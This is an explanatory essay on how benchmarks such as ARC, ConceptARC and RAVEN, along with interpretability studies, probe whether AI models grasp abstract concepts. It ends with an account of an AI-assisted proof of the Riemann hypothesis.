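A model tested on photographs of familiar objects can draw on what it already knows about them. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, to depend on as little prior knowledge as possible. Each task gives a few pairs of grids, with up to 30×30 cells in up to ten colours. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell in the result counts as failure. The rules involve basic ideas such as objects, number and simple spatial relations.

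The best program in a 2020 competition on the original ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, solved about 21% of the hidden tasks. The winner of a 2024 competition solved about 54%, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% on a different hidden set, or 88% with more computation. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models have now exceeded human performance on ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, is substantially harder by design.

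A high score on a mixture of tasks doesn't show which concepts a solver has. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), Odouard and Mitchell argued that a tester should choose one concept and vary everything else. Their main example was RAVEN, a set of puzzles in which the solver completes a 3×3 array of shapes by choosing one of eight answers. In the original version, the wrong answers were copies of the right one with a feature changed, so a solver could find the right answer by picking the most common value of each feature. Networks that saw only the eight answers, without the puzzle, could score over 90%.

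Odouard and Mitchell tested two networks that judged each answer separately and so could not use this trick. They wrote 210 new puzzles about sameness, in which what stayed the same might be a colour, a number of objects, or the match between an inner and an outer shape. The better network's accuracy fell from 89% on ordinary test puzzles to 62% on these, and the other's fell from 73% to 49%. No people tried the new puzzles, so some of the drop may be because the puzzles are harder.

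ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to ARC. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "count", with ten tasks each and three test grids per task. One "top and bottom" task requires the solver to remove the highest and lowest objects. Another might use the same concept to pick out a single object or move it below a line. A solver that had only learned to delete things at the edge of a grid would pass the first task but fail the others.

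### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues gave ConceptARC to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. As in most ARC tests, the models received each grid as rows of numbers, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The models could therefore use rules about the numbers that a person looking at the colours would never consider. In the following invented task, each grid has one row, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle.

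| Grid | Colour in the middle | Middle value when sorted by number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 4 7 (example) | 4 | 4 |
| 9 5 2 (example) | 5 | 5 |
| 8 3 6 (test) | 3 | 6 |

Both rules fit the examples, but only the first involves position. In a real task of this kind, Claude's rule was to find the rarest colour numbers, sort them and output the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and also happened to give the right answer on the test grid.

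The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect. With text grids and the ability to run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the test grids right, compared with 73% for people. The stated rule was unintended or incorrect for about 27% of the correct grids from both o3 and Gemini, 19% of those from Claude and 7% of those from people.

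The difference between people and the models is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the share of unintended rules would be 26% for people, almost the same as for o3. If they resembled the classified rules, it would be about 9%. People also saw coloured pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested what rules people would find in the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that other researchers have used scores on the same number grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

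A stated rule might not be the one a model used, but the grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. But when each model repeated 48 of the test grids three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases. A model that gives an unintended rule on one attempt may therefore give the intended one on the next.

A more direct test would assign the numbers to different colours and see whether the answers change, as they would if the model used a rule about the size of the numbers rather than about position. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that models depend on the standard numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

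### Ten test grids for each rule

When a task has only three test grids, a model can easily pass by using an unintended rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts. It combines a layout (such as a box surrounded by markers), a way of selecting objects (such as those inside the box) and an action (such as colouring them green). The set has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each concept, and each task has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent or ambiguous rules.

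They tested eight reasoning models, again with the grids as text. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00%. The table shows some of the easiest and hardest concepts.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Extend to boundary | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Above and below | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Inside and outside | 58.0% | 61.3% |
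| Order | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| Same and different | 36.3% | 44.1% |
| Count | 33.3% | 27.5% |

The models did best on tasks where the rule depended on an object's place in the grid and worst on tasks where they had to compare or count objects. The researchers required all eight models to have public weights so that others could repeat the work. The results therefore don't show how the leading closed models would do.

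Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten test grids for only 23.17% of the tasks, but it may have found the right rule for more of them, because solving all ten grids also requires applying the rule ten times without error. A model that found the right rule for 70% of the tasks, but had a 10% chance of misapplying it on each grid, would get 63% of the grids right (0.7 × 0.9) and complete 24% of the tasks (0.7 × 0.9¹⁰). Those figures are very close to Qwen's.

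Slips can't be the whole explanation, however, because such a model would get every grid wrong in the other 30% of tasks, and Qwen did so in only about 7%. For many tasks, it must have followed a rule that worked on only some grids, as an unintended rule would.

More examples can rule out more of these partial rules. The researchers also trained a small network called VARC on the tasks themselves. With three examples per task, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and completed 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and completed 58.3%. VARC had far more training data with 24 examples, so these results don't show how much the extra examples would help a large model that reads them in a prompt.

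### Grouping by action

Mondorf and colleagues also examined whether the models represent tasks that share a concept in similar ways. For each task, they recorded a model's internal activity just after it had processed the three examples, then averaged the results over eight sets of examples.

Suppose task A is to recolour the objects inside a box, task B is to recolour the objects above a line, and task C is to remove the objects inside a box. A and B share an action, while A and C share the concept of inside. If the activity for A is more like the activity for B, the model is grouping the tasks by action. The researchers calculated how often two tasks with the same label were closer than two with different labels, where chance would give 50%. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where grouping by action was strongest, the results were:

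| Tasks share | Closer than tasks that don't |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% |
| Concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

Half of the 16 concepts are actions, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", so the concept score may partly reflect actions too. The other half, including "inside and outside", mainly determine which objects to select, and selection had the lowest score.

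Tasks with the same action might look alike. To check whether this explained the score for actions, the researchers compared only tasks with the same type of layout and similar colours, sizes and numbers of changed cells. The score fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. Measuring similarity directly from those visible features gave a score of about 60%.

This is good evidence that the model represents actions such as recolouring, moving and removing in a way that holds across very different scenes, so these representations are abstract in the sense used here. It doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of inside, because a model can represent a concept clearly without grouping tasks mainly by it. VARC also grouped tasks mainly by action, but its tasks about expanding the edges of objects formed separate clusters for objects inside a region and objects outside one.

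The study also doesn't show that the models use these groupings to solve the tasks, as its authors acknowledge. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's representation towards another group and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests for visual concepts include a similar test of causality.

### Seeing, finding the rule and writing the grid

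A model can fail an ARC task because it misreads the grids, doesn't find the rule, or makes a mistake in producing the answer. Comparing results on text and image versions of the tasks helps to separate these causes. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. Beger and colleagues found the same in newer models. The table gives their results when the models could run Python code.

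| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, pictures | Intended rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The models clearly struggle with pictures in large part because they misperceive them. They often got even the size of the grid wrong. When o3 could not use Python to analyse the image, it scored only 5.6% on pictures.

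With pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, by 17.7 percentage points in Gemini's case. Judging by the grids alone would therefore underestimate how often Gemini found the concept, whereas with text it gives too favourable an impression. A rough view of a picture may be enough to notice that the top and bottom objects disappear, but producing the right grid requires the exact position of every cell.

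A model that states the intended rule but produces the wrong grid may have misread the test picture or made a mistake in writing the answer. A tester could separate these causes by asking the model to copy the test grid unchanged, once from a picture and once from text. If it can copy the grid from text but not from a picture, it has trouble reading the picture. If it can copy from both but still fails when told the rule, it has trouble applying the rule.

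With text grids, a model receives the colour of every cell directly, so poor vision can't explain why the models that Mondorf and colleagues tested did so badly at counting. But these tasks require the solver to show the count as coloured bars or stripes drawn over the original grid, which the researchers suggest may be harder and less familiar than the separate bars ConceptARC usually uses. A model that counted five objects correctly but put one stripe in the wrong column would score nothing. Asking for the number as well as the grid would show how many of these failures come from counting.

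## How much do these tests say about understanding?

If a network colours exactly the objects inside a box in many grids, people might make three claims about it that are easy to confuse. The first is that it has an abstract representation of "inside", meaning a pattern of internal activity that stands for the concept regardless of the objects' colours and positions. The second is that it uses this representation whenever a task calls for it. The third and strongest is that it understands what "inside" means.

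A network can have a representation without using it. Freiesleben sets two conditions before a part of a network counts as representing a concept. The part has to become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it has to change the concept's role in the network's answers. A probe can check only the first condition, but checking the second requires an intervention, and the result holds only for the task tested. For example, OthelloGPT uses its representation of the board to choose legal moves, but similar networks did not consistently use theirs when they learned new tasks.

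| Test | Evidence of an abstract representation | Evidence that the network uses it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal activity | Good, if the input alone doesn't give the answer away | None |
| Faster learning of a later task | Good, if a contrast task helps much less | Only for learning that task |
| Changed wording or appearance | Indirect | Good, for the kinds of change tried |
| Definition compared with use | Indirect | Good, for the uses compared |
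| Editing or erasing internal activity | Good | Good, for the task tested |

None of these results settles whether a network understands, because that also depends on what understanding is.

### How much does a pass count?

How much a pass shows depends on what else could have produced it. Suppose a model with the right concept would answer each of ten altered questions correctly with probability 0.9. It would get all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model that relied on a particular shortcut, and so had to guess between two answers each time, would do so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Ten right answers therefore favour the concept over the shortcut by more than 350 to 1.

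If the rival explanation is only that the model matches "some pattern or other", that pattern might give any accuracy from 0 to 100%. If every accuracy is equally likely, the probability of ten right answers out of ten is 1/11, or 0.09, and the same result favours the concept by less than 4 to 1. Ten wrong answers would be equally probable, so no score can be strong evidence against an explanation this vague.

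Testers can make a passing result more informative by identifying the shortcut in advance and choosing questions on which it gives the wrong answer. HANS does this with word overlap, and An and colleagues' contrast task did it with practice at translating.

### Errors that people share

In most tests, people are the standard for having a concept, but people also make the kinds of errors that critics count against models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested 142 people and 46 language models on two-choice questions about everyday situations. People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Gemma-4-12B, whose answers were most like people's, scored 61%.

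In one type of question, an object is north of someone called Ali, who then turns around. The object is still north of Ali, whatever it is. People got 64% of these questions right when the object was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting.

Other details mattered far more. If coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the coffee gets colder, and 79% of people recognised this. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. Gemma-4-12B was more sensitive than people to such substitutions, and its answers to these questions correlated moderately with people's answers (r = 0.40).

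Carelessness can't explain all of these mistakes. The researchers gave the questions to another 70 people, then asked each person again the questions that person had got wrong. People often made the same mistake again, and some wrote justifications for it.

The wording of a question may explain a wrong answer better than a lack of understanding does. When a question about stew mentions a stove, readers may assume that the stove matters and that the stew is on it, as stew usually is. Someone who answers "warmer" may have made that assumption and still understand how heat works. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a similar argument about an earlier study in which models seemed to comprehend simple statements less well than people. Both people and weaker models had particular trouble where a reader might reasonably infer something beyond the literal words. The paper also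 argues that the earlier study overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'.

### Can a test that people fail show a missing concept?

We wouldn't conclude from the stew error that people lack a concept of heating, so the same error doesn't by itself show that a model lacks one. The test still measures how reliably a person or model uses the concept without a reminder, which matters to anyone who depends on the answer.

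A system's behavior after the error is more informative. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* acknowledges that people who get the painting wrong can reconsider and see their mistake. A tester could ask people and models where the stew is, without hinting at the answer, and then repeat the original question. A system that corrects itself had the concept and failed to apply it. If it correctly says that the stew is on the table but then repeats the error, the case for a missing concept is much stronger.

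The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause of the errors. They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed the relation that determines the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed only an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain". They then copied the activity of one attention head at a time from a variant into the original question and measured how much the answer shifted. Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the irrelevant content.

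Switching off the content heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The paper concludes that everyday reasoning in people and models relies heavily on pattern matching.

The conclusion about models is reasonable for these questions, but the method favours it. The researchers measured how closely models resembled people across questions that differ partly in content, so heads chosen for their sensitivity to content were always likely to account for much of the resemblance. The conclusion about people rests only on their answers being similar to the models', because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person. The most accurate models also resembled people less, and the researchers could not inspect how those models worked.

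### Learning rules from examples

Answering everyday questions requires knowledge of things like stoves and cities. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (*Journal of Memory and Language*, 2025) avoids this by using an old laboratory task with invented words. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave language models small sets of shapes and asked which ones were "wudsy". After each set, the models received the right answers and could revise their guess about the rule. Of the 112 rules, 34 concerned only an object's own features, such as "blue or small", and 78 also required logic about the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object".

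An earlier study had given the same lists to about 22 people for each rule. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when there had been the most opportunity to learn.

| | Own features | Other objects matter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

The scores in the second column are less impressive than they look, because GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 70.9% on those rules after seeing 14 sets instead of 25. A model can evidently get most of the labels right with little grasp of the rule.

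When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule as well as label objects, the stated rule agreed with 96.3% of the labels it gave for feature rules. By the end, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the feature rules and for none of the others. For "the only blue circle", it gave "small blue circle", which fitted 98% of the labels it had seen but left out the requirement that the circle be the only one.

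People may do the same. The earlier researchers asked participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to analyse, so it isn't known whether people also fail this test of the concept.

Loo and colleagues then compared how people and models learn over time. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, including the wrong ones, and used it to predict people's answers to new lists. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in those answers, more than the best existing program with logical operators built in. When they fine-tuned it on the correct answers instead, it got 92.7% of the labels right but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers.

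This fine-tuning transferred to new combinations of familiar parts, but hardly at all to rules that needed a new logical idea. Leaving 20 rules out of the training made no significant difference to how well the model predicted people's answers on them. Most of those rules probably shared parts with rules the model had trained on, as "circle or blue, but not both" does with its negation. Rules about the majority or minority colour in a set used a logical idea absent from the training, and the fine-tuning made almost no difference on those.

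Loo and colleagues conclude that neural networks deserve to be taken seriously as models of human logical thought. Their results support this for rules about features, but don't establish that people and models reach their answers in the same way. Jake Russin, a researcher who was not involved, points out in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that training on human language rewards imitation of human thinking. A close match might come from shared principles or from imitation alone.

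Imitation is a less likely explanation when networks learn only from the task. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers on a task that they could solve by applying a rule or by recalling earlier answers. People and networks responded in very similar ways to changes in how varied and how repetitive the examples were.

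Other evidence suggests that models become less like people as they improve. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and superhuman memory. Likeness to people is therefore a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Is high-level pattern matching a form of understanding?

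The best argument that pattern matching is a form of understanding is that everyday events have many causes and details that look irrelevant often matter, so a mind that responds to the whole situation will usually do better than one that reduces it to an abstract rule. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* adds that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes call 798 odd, and that many who get it right consider it "less even" than 400. If people understand even numbers despite this, sensitivity to irrelevant content can't rule out understanding in a model. Models can also recover meaning from texts written in nonsense words, which suggests that the patterns they match can be quite abstract.

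One reply is that a person who calls 798 odd can correct the mistake by looking at the last digit, so they have a rule they can use to override the habit. Another is that the word "pattern" has become too broad. If it covers everything from matching pixels to applying Newton's law, calling something pattern matching doesn't predict any particular error. Defenders of this view could answer by specifying which patterns a model uses and which changes should break them.

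An opposing view is that understanding requires the ability, which people have, to generalise from a few cases to many others. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and language models the same unfamiliar material, using fine-tuning for the models. People generalised robustly, while the models largely failed to and were influenced more than people by their prior expectations. The people who did best had actively formed efficient representations of the material. On this view, a system that has to be trained on each new variant thousands of times has learned the variants without learning what connects them.

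This is good evidence of a difference in learning, but slow learning can still lead to deep knowledge. Someone who takes twenty years to learn chess may understand it very well. Fine-tuning is also only one way to give a model new material, and the same model may generalise differently from examples in its prompt. Human generalisation would be an odd test of understanding anyway, because a system that got both the coffee and the stew right would then count as understanding less.

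### Several kinds of understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), argue that such disputes often continue because people mean different things by "understand". They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates

d = ½ · g · t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. It scores 76%, because it ignores air resistance.

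On an *ability-based* account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do, so on this test LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a *model-based* account, it is a matter of what the system has inside, such as a representation of how distance depends on time, which EQUATION has and LOOK-UP lacks. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table.

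Understanding comes in degrees on either account. A third program might store the distances for one second (4.9 metres) and two seconds (19.6 metres) and draw a straight line through them. It would answer 12.25 metres for 1.5 seconds, where the formula gives 11.0, and 49 metres for four seconds, where the formula gives 78.4. It has captured something about falling, but only over a short range. A transfer test would also separate the other two programs. To predict falls on the Moon, EQUATION needs one new number, while LOOK-UP needs a new entry for every time.

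Chen and colleagues describe two more requirements that some people set for understanding. The first concerns the system's history. If a network labels a picture "class 949", only its training connects that number with strawberries. The second concerns experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl hasn't felt it yet, and a better definition wouldn't help. Transfer tests and surface-change tests can't show that a system meets either requirement.

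This approach is appealing because it makes people specify which system they mean, what it is supposed to understand, and whether a test score is part of understanding or only evidence of it. The last question matters in transfer tests because how fast a network learns is itself an ability, but testers usually measure it as evidence of what is inside the network.

One objection to having several accounts of understanding is that almost any claim can be true under one of them. A company could wait for the results and then pick the account that suits its product. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing an account by purpose. Performance may matter most for a tool, while a scientist who studies a model to learn about thought needs to know what is inside it. History and experience matter more for a therapist or companion. This answers the objection only if people choose the account before they see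 the results.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If understanding depends on what a network has inside, it would help to know whether other networks trained on the same task develop the same things. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, looked for groups of inputs that have an effect only in combination. Their example is "green hand", an expression for a beginner. For two words, the combined effect is

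I = v(both words) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where v is the network's score for an answer. If the score for "beginner" is 5 with both words, 1 with either word alone and 0.5 with neither, then I = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. That part of the score comes from the combination.

A network with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible groups of inputs, but only about 20 to 80 had much effect on any one answer. A list of 30 to 100 groups usually covered at least 60 to 80% of the important ones across examples of the same class. When Li and Zhang trained two networks on the same task, 50 to 95% of one network's important groups were also important in the other. For groups chosen at random, the overlap was usually below 5%. The groups with the strongest effects were the most likely to recur.

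Li and Zhang caution that the calculation alone can't show that a network has concepts, because the effects of all the groups add up to the network's score whatever function it computes. The groups also became less stable when the researchers added wrong labels or noise to the training data. When colour alone was enough to identify the answer, the networks relied much less on combinations.

Calling these groups concepts is also questionable. In one task, which used finished games of noughts and crosses, a typical group might be the three squares of the middle row. A network could detect each of the eight winning lines separately, and have the same eight detectors as every other network, without any general concept of three in a row. Stability across networks may show only that they learned from the same data, and networks can share a shortcut as easily as a concept.

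Another tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, gives less stable results. It describes a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, which it learns from examples of that activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one network from different random starts. In one case, with lists of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in every list. The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders.

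Much of the instability may also be unimportant. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappeared carried most of the information the network needed for its predictions. The others mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually.

A feature's strength inside a network is also a poor guide to how well the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute two features of a string of 0s and 1s. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its activity. In a plot of the two main directions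 of that variation, only the easy feature was visible.

Training the network on the hard fact first reduced the difference but did not remove it. The network also represented facts more weakly when they were true less often, even though it output them just as accurately. Someone who looked only at the strongest patterns would therefore conclude that the network did something simple and miss a rule it followed without error. Comparisons between networks, or between networks and brains, can mislead in the same way, since two systems can look alike just because both represent the easy features strongly.

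### What do new proofs show?

Critics can often suspect that a model has already seen the answers to a test, but not when the test is a problem that nobody had solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September.

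The proof rules out the simplest rival explanation, that Claude recited an answer from its training data. It also rules out blind search. If a proof had only 1,000 steps and two options at each, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes, a number with 302 digits. A checker can reject invalid steps, but most valid steps don't help complete the proof, and a checker can't identify the ones that do, so something in the process had to recognise promising ideas.

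Claude's share of that is harder to judge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, first in an easier area of mathematics and then in one where combining two ideas looked possible. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end. Chen and colleagues would call the mathematician, the model and the checker a distributed system, which may understand something that none of its parts understands alone. The proof is strong evidence about what the three can do together.

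Solving a famous problem is also weak evidence that a model can solve easier ones. A model can be excellent at number theory and still fail to notice that a question about a cowboy contains no trick. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, failed most of the altered riddles, although it had to answer them immediately and had no checker to reject its mistakes.

The proof also shows the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The potemkin tests found models that could explain a concept but not use it, whereas here the use succeeded without an explanation, or at least without one that people could follow.

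A tester could still check for understanding by changing the problem. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with Riemann's zeta function but violates the corresponding hypothesis. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function. The tester could ask Claude to name that step and the property of Riemann's function it depends on. Substituting the Davenport-Heilbronn function into the Lean code would show whether the answer was right.
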